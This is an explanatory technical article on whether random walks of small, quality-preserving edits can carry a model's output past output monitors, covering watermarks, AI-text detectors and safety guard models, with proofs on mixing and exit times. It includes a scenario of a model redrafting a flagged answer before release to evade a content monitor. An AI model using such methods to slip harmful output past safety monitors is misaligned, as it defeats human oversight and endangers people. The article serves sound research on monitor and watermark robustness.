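# Whether Repeated Small Edits Can Move a Model's Output Past a Monitor Without Lowering Its Quality

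## What an output monitor is and what a local edit search does

An output monitor is a procedure that checks a language model's output, such as an essay, an answer or a program, and either flags it or lets it pass. Some monitors are used to detect machine-written text, and others to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A monitor's flagged region is the set of all outputs it flags.

Suppose a model writes an essay and a monitor flags it. Someone then makes a local edit, which is a change to a small part of the output, such as a word, a short span or a sentence. If the essay still answers the assignment as well as before, they keep the edit; otherwise, they restore the old wording. After repeating this hundreds of times, they run the monitor again to see whether it still flags the essay.

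Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) state this question mathematically in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They assume a quality function Q that scores, from 0 to 1, how well an output y answers a prompt x. The editor starts from a flagged output y and succeeds by reaching some y′ that the monitor passes, with Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). A looser version allows a small loss γ and requires only Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) − γ. Q can't be observed directly, so a quality judge, which may be a model or a person, estimates it. A long run of edits chosen to satisfy one judge may exploit that judge's mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues steered their edits with GPT-3.5 and reward models (networks trained to predict which answers people prefer) and had a different model, GPT-4, grade the results. A quality-checked walk is a sequence of random local edits in which an edit is kept only if quality stays above a set level.

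### Three kinds of monitor

A keyed watermark is a statistical signal that a model's provider plants in text and later detects, using the same secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains Claude's watermark with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and a reader will hardly care which. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with the watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine it. Anyone who holds the key can later count how often a text's word choices match it. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates the count with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words have a good substitute. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary text.

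A watermark therefore needs places where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. Program code often has to be exact, so it carries less of the signal than prose does. Anthropic expects light editing to leave the watermark at least partly in place and a rewrite that replaces every word to remove it. Chains of small edits fall between these two cases.

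An AI-text detector has no key, so it uses only the writing to judge whether a machine produced it. One clue is phrasing that models overuse, such as the word "quietly", an example Anthropic mentions. The forum LessWrong runs one of these detectors on submissions. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* says that posts by established users, like those by newcomers, would be automatically rejected if they scored above a threshold, which the site was lowering.

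A watermark's designer draws the key at random, independently of anything people write, and can therefore bound the false positive rate (the share of outputs that should pass but get flagged) without knowing what human prose looks like. The maker of an AI-text detector has no key and therefore no such guarantee, so Zhang and colleagues leave these detectors out of their formal result.

A content monitor flags an output for what it contains or does, whoever wrote it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that detect harmful outputs and requests for restricted biology tasks. When one of them is triggered, a less capable model takes over the request. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately set the boundary to also catch some material that is very likely harmless. It narrowed the boundary in August 2026, which cut biology-related switches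 to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests.

Many content monitors are guard models, secondary models that give each response a safety score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a score between 0 and 1 with a cutoff at 0.5. The paper also shows that rewording a refusal can be enough to move its score across the cutoff. One guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98, which counts as safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

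### Who edits, and what the editor learns

The editor may be the user, a rewriting service or the generating model itself, and which of these is realistic depends on where the monitor sits. A student who has copied an essay out of a chat window can take their time editing it before a teacher runs a detector. A content monitor usually sits between the model and the user, as *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes, so the user never receives the flagged text in full, though part of it may appear on screen before a streaming monitor stops the rest. In that case, the editor would more naturally be the model, or a program built around it, redrafting an answer before release. When a user rewords the request and tries again, each attempt produces a new output rather than a small edit of the last one, so this is not a local edit search.

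An editor does not need a model as strong as the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues assume only that weaker open models can propose edits and that something can grade them. They point out that the watermarked model can do the grading. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) explain in *Watermarking in the Sand* that its watermark does not interfere with grading, because a yes-or-no answer or a single number is too short to carry one.

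Rewriting services, which their sellers call humanizers, charge a fee to alter text so that it won't be flagged as AI-written. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one of them, Undetectable AI, promises a refund if its output is still flagged as not human, and its marketing claimed more than 22 million users as of March 2026. Customers receive only the finished text and cannot tell whether it came from many small edits or a single rewrite, so a service's success is at best indirect evidence about local edits.

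The information an editor gets from the monitor matters at least as much as who the editor is. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access to a watermark detector: no access, a yes-or-no verdict, a p-value for the whole text (the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high), and a score for every token, the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit. The last two give the editor much the same information, since an editor can estimate a token's score by comparing the p-values with and without it. A verdict or a score shows the editor when to stop, and a score also shows which words to change.

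In their tests, the type of access made a large difference for some watermarks. The editor could replace about 10% of the words in texts that averaged 360 tokens. Against one common watermark with a single key, the edits succeeded 1.5% of the time with no access, 1.6% with a verdict and 72.2% with token scores. Against another single-key scheme, the figures were 8.6%, 10.7% and 15.9%. The number of edits was limited and no quality judge checked each one, so these results are weak evidence of what a longer, quality-checked walk would do. But the assumption that "the editor can query the monitor" is too vague to reason from, because success can depend heavily on what the monitor returns.

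All three levels exist in practice. Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview, open to regulators, the press, researchers and some other organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, so most people who edit Claude's text get no feedback from it. A user of Fable 5 can see when the system switches to the weaker model, which amounts to a verdict. For AI-text detectors, even scores are easy to get. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, used a public leaderboard that publishes seven commercial detectors' scores for every rewritten text.

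Effort also limits the search. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) limits the number of model calls, candidate edits or optimisation steps each attacker can use. A proof that a walk eventually leaves the flagged region is of little use to an editor who can take only two hundred steps if the walk needs a million.

### Preserving quality and preserving meaning

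The function Q compares an output with the prompt, not with the text the editor started from. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for an essay, and the editor can replace the watermarked essay with any other that would get the same grade, even one that argues the opposite case. This is much easier than paraphrasing, because there are far more good essays on a topic than good rewordings of one essay.

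*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* sets a stricter condition, requiring an attack to maintain a score that measures how much of the original text's content survives. Edits that gradually turn the text into a different essay of equal quality would fail this condition, even though they would succeed in a study that requires only quality to be maintained. Results from one kind of study therefore do not transfer directly to the other.

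A rewritten text can keep the general meaning of the original and still get details wrong. Wang and colleagues checked whether the rewriting services preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. All 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one such item in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrasings or rhetorical questions, where a change does little harm, but counting only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still altered something in at least a fifth of the documents. The sample was only 20 documents per tool, and AI systems rather than people validated the checking program. How much such errors lower quality depends on what the text is for, since a wrong date may do a student no harm but make a press release false. A judge that checks only general resemblance will miss these errors.

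With a content monitor, quality is hard to separate from what the monitor is meant to flag. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives the grading rules of HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Vague or very short answers do not count, and neither do answers that discuss the behaviour without carrying it out. By these rules, a high-quality answer contains the harmful material that the monitor is there to flag. The editor can no longer switch to a different answer of equal quality, since that answer would be harmful too, and must instead find a wording that keeps the substance but that the monitor fails to recognise. The two refusals that Pinneri and Louizos compared suggest that wording alone can change the verdict, at least for harmless text.

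The opposite extreme is a prompt with only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a prescribed format for the solution. Any edit to that answer would lower its quality. Zhang and colleagues reply that no watermark can exist in this case either, since watermarking also requires many good outputs to choose among. Their reply does not apply to content monitors, which can flag a unique answer as easily as any other.

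### Random walks on outputs

The acceptable outputs for a prompt form a graph, in which two outputs are linked if one local edit turns the first into the second. A quality-checked walk moves along these links. Each step tries a random edit and keeps it if the result is good enough. Otherwise the text stays the same. The next step depends only on the current text, not on the edits that led to it, which makes the walk a Markov chain.

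Over a long run, such a walk spends a certain share of its time at each output, and these shares make up its stationary distribution, usually written π. If the current text is a random draw from π, the text after one more step also has distribution π. The flagged share, π(F), is the probability that a draw from π falls in the flagged region F.

Two conditions ensure that the walk settles into π from any starting point. The first is irreducibility, which means the walk can get from any acceptable output to any other. This can fail even when there are many good outputs. For example, if a program uses a variable in ten places, renaming it in only one of them breaks the program. A walk that edits one place at a time and cannot pass through broken versions will never reach the fully renamed program, even though it works just as well. The second condition is aperiodicity, which means the walk isn't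 locked into a fixed cycle, such as alternating between two sets of outputs on even and odd steps. A walk that sometimes stays put avoids this.

The mixing time measures how long the settling takes. Card shuffling is the familiar case: each shuffle rearranges the deck only partly, but after enough of them the order reveals almost nothing about how the deck began. For a precise definition, let d(t) be the largest difference, over all starting points and all sets of outputs, between the probability that the walk is in the set after t steps and the probability that π gives to that set. The mixing time is the first t at which d(t) falls below a fixed tolerance, often 1/4. The flagged region is one of those sets, so if Y(t) is the text after t steps, then

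|Pr[Y(t) ∈ F] − π(F)| ≤ d(t).

Once d(t) is small, the chance that the monitor flags the text is close to the flagged share, no matter how deep inside the flagged region the walk started. Zhang and colleagues used this fact, along with the low false positive rate of a usable watermark, to prove that a fast-mixing walk removes any keyed watermark. But if nearly every good answer to a harmful request lies in the flagged region, the monitor will still flag almost everything the walk produces, even if the walk mixes perfectly.

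An editor who gets a verdict after each edit can stop when the walk first leaves the flagged region, without waiting for mixing. The exit time is the number of steps this takes. An editor without a verdict cannot tell when the walk has left the region, and has to continue until a text from the walk would probably pass. The editor in Zhang and colleagues' proof gets no verdicts, and needs to know only an upper limit on the mixing time.

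### A toy space

In a small invented example, a text has 100 word positions, each filled by one of two equally suitable words. A secret key marks one word in each pair. The monitor counts the marked words in a text and flags the text if there are 65 or more.

For a local edit, the editor, who does not know which words carry the mark, picks a position at random and tosses a fair coin to decide which of that position's two words goes there. About half of these edits leave the text unchanged. Without them, the walk would be periodic, because every edit would swap a word and the number of marked words would alternate between odd and even. All the texts are equally good, so the quality check never rejects an edit, and any text can be turned into any other in at most 100 swaps.

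In Claude's watermark, the preceding words partly determine which choices match the key, so replacing one word can also change whether the next few match. Most words in a real paragraph have no equally good substitute, and some edits would make sense only in pairs. The assumption of equal quality also fits a watermark far better than a content monitor, because on a harmful task the marked words would often be the ones that make the answer useful, and removing them would tend to fail the quality check.

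## The theorem that a fast-mixing walk removes any keyed watermark

Zhang and colleagues released their theorem in 2023 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. It covers every keyed watermark. If an editor can judge quality and random local edits mix quickly over the good answers to a prompt, the editor can turn a watermarked answer into one that is at least as good and that the detector probably won't flag. The editor doesn't need to know how the watermark works.

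### Strong and weak watermarks

The theorem is about strong watermarks. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to at most a tenth of the words. At a minimum, it has to survive copying and pasting. A provider could meet that minimum by ending every answer with a sentence saying that an AI wrote it, but anyone could remove this watermark by deleting the sentence.

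Barak (2023), who coauthored the result, says in the talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* that people usually mean strong watermarks when they speak of watermarking, but that weak ones still have uses. They can keep machine-written text out of training data, for example, or make cheating less convenient. The theorem doesn't apply to weak watermarks, because a long walk would soon exceed any limit on how many words the editor may change.

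In other respects the setting favours the watermark's designer. The key is secret, the detector sees the prompt as well as the output, and the provider may alter the model's internals in any way. If a watermark can be removed even then, it can also be removed when the designer has fewer advantages. Zhang and colleagues consider an editor whose own models are weaker than the watermarked one, since someone who could produce equally good text without it would have no reason to edit.

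### The two oracles and the graph

Cryptographers call a black box that answers one kind of question an oracle. The proof gives the editor two of them. The quality oracle takes a prompt x and an output y and returns the exact score Q(x, y). The perturbation oracle, P, takes an output and returns a randomly edited version. For some fixed number e above zero, it must satisfy

Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ e

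for every prompt and every output. Most edits may fail. If e is 0.1, nine edits in ten can make the text worse, and the editor simply makes about ten times as many attempts. But this condition alone is nearly empty, since an oracle that always returned the text unchanged would satisfy it with e = 1. The real demand is on where the edits can lead.

For a given prompt, let G(q) be the graph of outputs that score at least q, linked by the edits the perturbation oracle can make. Zhang and colleagues assume that G(q) is irreducible and aperiodic for every prompt and every q between a minimum, q_min, and 1. Edits must therefore be able to connect any two outputs that meet a threshold in this range without falling below it along the way. If quality came in letter grades, edits would have to connect all the essays worth a B or better without passing through a C, and all the A essays without passing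 through a B.

### The proof

The editor first queries the quality oracle for the watermarked text's score, q₀, and uses it as the minimum for a quality-checked walk. The score can rise and fall during the walk, but never below q₀. The walk therefore stays inside G(q₀), and the final text is at least as good as the original.

Since G(q₀) is irreducible and aperiodic, the walk converges to a single stationary distribution π. After the mixing time, the walk's distribution is close to π, even though the walk started in the flagged region.

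The remaining step concerns the key. The stationary distribution depends on the prompt, the floor and the perturbation oracle's edits, and the provider draws the key independently of how the oracle edits. A draw from π is therefore like an essay by someone who has never used the watermarked model. The false positive rate covers exactly such texts. If it is α, then for every fixed text y, a randomly drawn key leads the detector to flag y with probability at most α. Let F_k be the flagged region when the key is k. Averaging over keys gives

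E_k[π(F_k)] = Σ_y π(y) · Pr_k[y ∈ F_k] ≤ α.

So the flagged share is at most α on average, and the detector still flags the final text with probability at most α plus a small error for incomplete mixing.

In the toy text with 100 positions, a coin toss decides each edit. Once the editor has picked every position at least once, which takes about 519 edits on average, every word depends on a coin toss instead of the key. The detector flags the result only if at least 65 of the 100 coins land on the marked word, which has a probability of about 0.18%. The walk leaves the flagged region without the editor looking for its boundary, because the region is a tiny part of the space.

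In their proof, Zhang and colleagues treat π as independent of the key, but π depends on the floor q₀, which is the score of a text that the model wrote using the key. In principle, π could therefore carry information about the key. For example, a watermark's key could select one of 100 possible quality scores. The model writes a text with exactly that score, and the detector flags every text that has it. Only one key in 100 flags any given text, so the false positive rate is 1%. But if most of the outputs that score at or above any floor score exactly at the floor, even a fully mixed walk will usually end at the score it started from, and the detector will flag the final text.

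The editor can avoid this by fixing the floor before seeing the text, but the final text may then score lower than the original. Alternatively, if quality has only m grades, there are at most m possible stationary distributions, each independent of the key, and the chance of a flag is at most mα, where α is the false positive rate. With five letter grades and a false positive rate of 1%, that bound is 5%. A real watermark that works through word choice is unlikely to depend on this gap, but the theorem as stated needs the repair.

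### The number of edits and the chance of success

Let T be the largest mixing time over all prompts and floors that the theorem covers. Zhang and colleagues count only accepted edits as steps of the walk, and each proposed edit is accepted with probability at least e, so the editor needs on the order of T/e proposals. If T were 1,000 and half of all edits preserved quality, about 2,000 proposals would be enough.

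The theorem gives a success probability of about (1 − α)/2. The half comes from the choice of q_min. Zhang and colleagues set q_min to the lowest median quality of watermarked outputs over all models and prompts, so a watermarked text has at least an even chance of scoring q_min or more. If it scores less, the theorem assumes nothing about the graph, and the proof counts the attempt as a failure. With a false positive rate of 1/10 and e = 1/2, the paper's corollary gives a success probability of about 9/20 after on the order of T proposals.

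That 45% is a guaranteed minimum rather than an estimate of how often a walk would work. A longer version of the theorem replaces the median with any percentile v. Apart from small error terms for incomplete mixing and for runs with too few accepted edits, the success probability becomes

(1 − v/100)(1 − α).

At the fifth percentile, with the same false positive rate, it is about 86%. But using this percentile requires the graph to be irreducible and aperiodic at lower quality levels too.

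### Convergence without a time limit

Irreducibility and aperiodicity guarantee that the walk converges, but not that it converges in a useful time. Suppose two large families of essays are connected by a single, rarely proposed edit. The graph is still irreducible, but the walk might take longer to cross from one family to the other than any editor would wait. Conductance, defined in the next section, measures such bottlenecks. The theorem's bound includes the mixing time T as an unknown, so the attack is efficient only if T is small.

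Zhang and colleagues do give a standard upper bound on the mixing time, of the order of

(1/(1 − g)) · log(1/(π_min · δ)).

Here δ is the tolerance for incomplete mixing, π_min is the smallest probability that π gives to any output, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. The closer g is to 1, the slower the mixing may be. Because of the logarithm, the number of good outputs isn't much of an obstacle. A text with 200 positions and ten equally good words for each has 10²⁰⁰ versions, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 460. A value of g close to 1 can be a much larger obstacle. If g is 0.99, the first factor is 100, and if g is a trillionth below 1, the factor is a trillion. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, point out that nobody can compute g for real text, because the matrix is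 far too large.

The speed can also depend heavily on the editing tool's settings. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied walks in which a language model repeatedly blanks out a word and fills it in again. They proved that a text of n words mixes in on the order of n log n steps if the words influence one another weakly enough and the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, is high. In their experiments, mixing behaviour changed abruptly as they varied the temperature and the length of the text. At any temperature above zero, the model gives every word some chance, so even the slow walks eventually converge.

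*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a later companion paper by a team that includes three of the theorem's six authors, gives a threshold for how much editing defeats detection. It describes the earlier theorem as showing only that the walk eventually succeeds, not exactly when. It models a watermark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size s, and assumes an editor who changes each symbol independently. Once the editor can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/s of the symbols, no detector can both catch the tampering reliably and keep its false positives rare. For two symbols the limit is one half. A fully mixed version of the toy text differs from the original in 50 of its 100 positions on average, which equals this limit. The result needs no oracles, but it doesn't show that anyone can change half the symbols without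 spoiling the text.

### What the editor has to know

The proof also assumes a quality oracle that never errs. Zhang and colleagues defend this with the rule of thumb that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, which they acknowledge they haven't proved. Experimental results are mixed on whether the assumptions hold well enough in practice. Zhang and colleagues' walks brought three published text watermarks below the usual detection threshold, while those of Harel-Canada and colleagues succeeded about a quarter of the time.

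Some designers have responded by limiting the editor's knowledge. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, put a watermark into the weights of a downloadable model by adding small random changes to its last layer. They prove that an attacker who removes it must ruin the model, provided the attacker is uncertain enough about the original weights. They cite Zhang and colleagues' theorem as a reason some condition of this kind is needed. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns an editor who can recognise good text and changes a single output, while Christ, Gunn and colleagues' proof concerns an attacker who has limited knowledge of good text and changes a whole model.

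### Why the proof needs a random key

The argument fails for a fixed classifier, such as an AI-text detector or a content monitor, because there is no key to average over. An AI-text detector's false positive rate usually comes from running it on human writing, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector flags texts drawn from π. If the editing tool is a language model, a long walk may well end up producing text that sounds machine-written, and the detector could flag nearly all of it even after perfect mixing. The mixing result still holds, but the share of texts flagged could be anything from 0 to 1.

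The perturbation oracle must not depend on the watermark key. If the editor asked the watermarked model to suggest new wording, its suggestions could reintroduce the watermark.

The guarantee is also an average over keys, whereas a provider may draw one key and use it for years. Some keys could have a flagged share much larger than α, but not many. Since the average is at most α, no more than a tenth of keys can have a flagged share above 10α. If the false positive rate α is one in a thousand, at least 90% of keys flag no more than 1% of what a fully mixed walk produces.

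### Prompts with few or scattered answers

Zhang and colleagues answered the objection about prompts with one right answer by arguing that nobody can watermark those either. Edelman and colleagues explain that a detector with a low false positive rate has to pass the vast majority of good outputs, so a watermark can only work if there are many of them. This shows that other good answers exist, but not that an editor can reach them. For example, a provider could have the model write a hundred separate answers and use the key to choose which one to release. This method needs a variety of answers, but it doesn't require that small edits can lead from one to the next.

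A thought experiment in the paper suggests that providers will have less freedom to watermark as models improve. It uses a hash function, a rule that turns any text into a number that looks random. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the editor adds the condition that the answer's 256-bit hash must be below 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good answer meets the condition with probability 1/N, so on average one of them does. If exactly one does, the model has to give that answer whatever the watermark key is.

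For large N, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one answer qualifies, a 37% chance that none does and a 26% chance that more than one does. The editor can retry by mixing a fresh random value into the hash, and can find N by binary search.

The thought experiment shows that a watermark depends on the choices the prompt leaves open, so a model that could follow arbitrarily exact instructions could be made to write without one. But the experiment involves no editing, so it isn't evidence that walks mix. It also assumes that the model can find the qualifying answer. An essay with only 40 places where two words fit equally well has 2⁴⁰ good versions, more than a trillion. Unless the hash is simple enough to work backwards from, the model would have to try about that many. Zhang and colleagues noted that the models of November 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple hash functions. A model that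 can run code can now do that easily, but it would still have to search for the answer.

The same construction can also be used against the theorem's broader message, because good answers can be numerous enough for a watermark but too scattered for a walk. If the condition is loosened so that about 1,000 of the trillion versions qualify, a provider who had several of these could use the key to choose among them. An editor has only the one that the provider released. Every edit produces a new hash with about a one-in-a-billion chance of qualifying (e ≈ 10⁻⁹ in the theorem's terms), so the editor needs around a billion proposals for each accepted edit.

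The provider also has to find those versions, at a billion attempts each, so such a watermark is practical only if the provider has something the editor lacks, such as far more computing power or a secret. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) gives a cryptographic example with a secret. It shows how to mark programs that compute pseudorandom functions, which look random to anyone without the function's own key. An adversary who receives a marked program can't produce an unmarked one that is correct on even a small fraction of inputs. So no efficient editor has a fast-mixing, quality-checked walk over the programs that compute such a function, because by the theorem that walk would remove the mark.

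In an essay, by contrast, changing one word usually leaves the rest acceptable. The theorem's conclusion is therefore plausible for ordinary prose prompts but may be false for tightly constrained ones. The size of e and the speed at which the walk mixes must be measured for each kind of task.

### Islands of good text

A prompt can have many good answers that a walk of small edits cannot connect. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a prompt that asks for a story, to which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both excellent answers. A walk from one to the other would have to pass through stories that are half of each. Most of those would be incoherent, and a strict quality check would reject them. The good answers would then form separate groups that the walk could not move between, so the graph would not be irreducible.

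Zhang and colleagues consider a milder version of this problem, in which the walk can't reach some good outputs but the model would hardly ever write them. They propose weighting each output by its probability under the model, so that the unreachable outputs count for little. This doesn't help when both islands contain stories that the model often writes.

But a walk may be able to remove a watermark without leaving its island. Suppose the good answers form m islands and the walk mixes well within each. Each island then has its own stationary distribution, and by the same counting argument used for quality grades, the chance of a flag is at most mα. With three islands and a false positive rate of 1%, that bound is 3%. A walk that never leaves *Star Wars* can still remove a watermark carried by the wording, as long as the wording can vary enough.

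The bound becomes useless when there are very many islands, and a watermark can exploit this by letting the key choose the island. In a story, the key might influence the characters' names or appearance. Zhang and colleagues accept that removing such a watermark may be impossible without changing those details, but they reply that the editor is free to change them, because the new story only has to be as good as the old one. However, every draft along the way must also be acceptable. If the editor renames a character one mention at a time, a careful judge will reject the intermediate drafts, just as it would reject a program with a variable renamed in only some places.

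Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. One is to let quality drop temporarily. The proof can allow this if the editor sets two quality floors in advance, a lower one for intermediate drafts and a higher one for the final text. The walk mixes over the larger graph that includes mediocre drafts, then continues until it reaches a text above the higher floor. The key still has no influence on where the walk stops. This takes longer, since good drafts may be rare among the mediocre ones.

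The other is to make larger edits, such as replacing every mention of a name at once or rewriting a whole scene. These can jump between islands but need a more capable editing tool. A tool that could turn *Star Wars* into another finished story of equal quality could write that story from scratch, so its owner would not need the watermarked text.

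## How long a walk stays in a flagged region

An editor who sees the monitor's verdict after every edit can stop at the first text that passes. The number of edits needed then depends on the exit time, and the mixing time is only a rough guide to it. Some walks leave the flagged region long before they mix, while others mix within several hundred steps but typically take more than a hundred thousand to leave.

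### Conductance

Let p(y → z) be the probability that one step of the walk turns text y into text z. The conductance of the flagged region F is

Φ(F) = [Σ π(y) · p(y → z)] / π(F),

where the sum runs over every flagged y and every unflagged z. For a walk that has already run for a very long time, the sum is the probability of being in F now and outside it one step later. Dividing by the flagged share π(F) gives the chance of leaving, given that the walk is in F. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, a standard textbook, call this quantity the bottleneck ratio. Over a long run, a walk enters F as often as it leaves, so an average visit lasts 1/Φ(F) steps.

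Conductance also limits how soon a walk can get out. Suppose the starting text is a random draw from π, restricted to flagged texts. To get out within t steps, the walk has to cross the boundary on at least one of them. In the long run, an outward crossing has the same probability at every step, π(F) · Φ(F), so the probability of at least one crossing in t steps is at most t times that. Dividing by π(F), because the walk starts in F, gives

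Pr[exit time ≤ t] ≤ t · Φ(F).

If the conductance is one in a million, a walk of 10,000 steps has at most a 1% chance of getting out.

This bound assumes that the walk starts from each text in F with probability proportional to how often it visits that text in the long run. A model's own outputs may be distributed quite differently, and a text at the edge of F may need only one edit to leave it, however low the conductance is. If the model is never more than K times as likely to start from a given flagged text as the bound assumes, the bound becomes K · t · Φ(F), but K would be hard to measure for a real model.

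Conductance can be low because few edits lead from flagged texts to unflagged ones, but also because the unflagged share, 1 − π(F), is small. The walk leaves F only as often as it enters, and it can enter only from outside, so Φ(F) is at most (1 − π(F))/π(F). If the flagged share is 99.9999%, the conductance is at most about one in a million, even for an editing tool that can jump between any two texts.

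### Conductance and mixing time

A walk that rarely leaves a region also mixes slowly, provided the region isn't most of the space. Levin and Peres prove that if π(F) is at most 1/2, the mixing time (with tolerance 1/4) is at least 1/(4Φ(F)). A mixed walk would spend at least half its time outside F, so a walk that starts in F and has less than a one-in-four chance of having left has not yet mixed. A conductance Φ(F) of one in a million therefore implies a mixing time of at least 250,000 steps. If π(F) is above 1/2, the same bound applies to the set of unflagged outputs, using that set's conductance.

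As Liu (2023) explains in *6.S891 Lecture 4*, a single set with low conductance is enough to prove that a walk mixes slowly. Proving fast mixing this way requires a bound for every set. Let Φ* be the smallest conductance of any set whose long-run share is at most one half. Cheeger's inequality relates it to the spectral gap γ, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of step probabilities:

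Φ*²/2 ≤ γ ≤ 2Φ*.

For a walk that stays put at least half the time, γ equals 1 − g in the previous section's notation, so a small gap means slow mixing.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the toy space of 100 two-word positions, Φ* is 1/200 and the gap is 1/100, which equals the upper bound. Now take a ring of 200 texts, where each edit leads to a neighbouring text or leaves the text unchanged. Its worst bottleneck is the same, with Φ* again 1/200, but its gap is only about 1/4,050, roughly one-fortieth of the upper bound. As such a ring grows, its gap shrinks in proportion to the square of Φ*, just as the lower bound does.

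Upper limits on the mixing time can also be very loose. Liu describes a method that picks a route of edits between every pair of texts and checks that no single edit lies on too many routes. For the toy space, this method shows only that the gap is at least 1/10,000, which gives an upper limit of about 350,000 steps under the standard formula. With the true gap, the formula gives about 3,500. The actual mixing time is closer to 230, so a high proven limit is not evidence that a monitor is safe.

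Ding and Peres (2013), in *Sensitivity of mixing times*, show that knowing the step probabilities fairly precisely may not be enough to determine the mixing time. They built graphs with N states where changing some link weights by a factor of at most 2 changes the mixing time by a factor of order log N/log log N. For 10²⁰⁰ texts, that ratio is about 75, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The same weight changes alter the gap only by a bounded factor. These graphs are artificial, and the paper also shows that the toy space is not sensitive in this way.

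Cheeger's inequality requires a reversible walk, in which each edit is as frequent in the long run as the edit that undoes it. A quality-checked walk is reversible if the editing tool is as likely to propose each change as its reversal and the judge applies a fixed threshold. Language models usually break this condition, as Sana and colleagues found for the masked models they tested. The bound on the exit time and the lower bound on the mixing time hold whether or not the walk is reversible.

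### Reaching large sets

For reversible walks, the mixing time has a direct meaning in terms of how long it takes to get somewhere. Let H(α) be the expected number of steps to reach a set whose long-run share is at least α, for the worst such set and the worst starting point. Peres and Sousi (2013), in *Mixing times are hitting times of large sets*, prove that for any α below 1/2,

c · H(α) ≤ mixing time ≤ C · H(α),

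where c and C depend only on α. The mixing time here is that of a walk that stays put on half its steps, which rules out periodic behaviour. Oliveira (2012), in *Mixing and hitting times for finite Markov chains*, proved the same result independently for walks in continuous time.

The lower bound holds because the walk can't have mixed if it probably hasn't reached a set where it should spend at least a share α of its long-run time. For the upper bound, Oliveira builds a nested series of sets, picks one at random and stops the walk when it first reaches that set. If the sets are picked with the right probabilities, the text where the walk stops is an exact draw from π. Most of the probability is on large sets, so the walk soon stops if large sets are quick to reach.

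An older theorem by Aldous, which both papers discuss, also covers small sets. The expected time to reach a set is at most a constant times the mixing time divided by the set's share. Applied to the unflagged outputs, this gives

expected exit time ≤ C · (mixing time)/(1 − π(F)),

with a different constant C. Fast mixing therefore guarantees a fairly quick exit from any starting text, unless nearly everything is flagged.

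Slow mixing does not guarantee that a walk will be slow to leave the region a particular monitor flags. It implies that some large set is hard to reach from some starting point, but the unflagged outputs may be a different set. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 texts. Within a group, one edit can turn any text into any other, but only a single link connects the groups. To cross, the walk has to reach the one text with the link and then choose that link out of 1,000 possible edits, so crossing takes about a million steps, and the mixing time is of the same order. The walk also takes about a million steps to leave the flagged region if the monitor flags all of one group and none of the other, but it usually takes only about two if the monitor flags half of each group.

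The same example explains why α can't exceed 1/2. Any set with more than half the total share must include part of both groups. For a fixed α above 1/2, the set includes at least a fixed fraction of each group, so the walk reaches it quickly without crossing between groups. Levin and Peres credit Griffiths, Kang, Oliveira and Patel with extending the result to α = 1/2 itself.

For walks that aren't reversible, Oliveira proves a version in which the walk stops at a random time instead of after a fixed number of steps. Levin and Peres consider a walk that drifts in one direction around a ring of n states. Its position is nearly uniform after about n steps if the number of steps is random, but only after on the order of n² steps if the number is fixed. An editor who gets no verdicts might therefore need far fewer edits on some walks if the stopping time is random.

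### Exit times in the toy space

The toy monitor flags a text if at least 65 of its 100 words are marked. Suppose the watermarked text has 80 marked words, 30 more than the 50 expected by chance. Each edit picks one position at random and redraws its word by a coin toss. Any given position has a 1% chance of being the one redrawn, so the expected excess shrinks by 1% per edit, and after t edits the expected count is

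50 + 30 · 0.99ᵗ.

The highest count that passes is 64. The expected count falls to 65 after about 69 edits and to 64 after about 76. Because the actual count fluctuates, the walk first leaves the flagged region slightly earlier, after 72 edits on average.

An editor that can't see the monitor's verdicts has to make more edits. After 76 edits, the monitor would still flag the text about 45% of the time. This probability falls to about 5% after 150 edits and 1% after 230.

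The mixing time is about ½ · n · log n for n positions, or 230 edits for n = 100. It is about three times the exit time because the monitor counts only marked words, whereas a mixed walk must be nearly independent of its starting text. On average, the text agrees with the original in about 73 positions after 76 edits and about 55 after 230, close to the 50 expected by chance.
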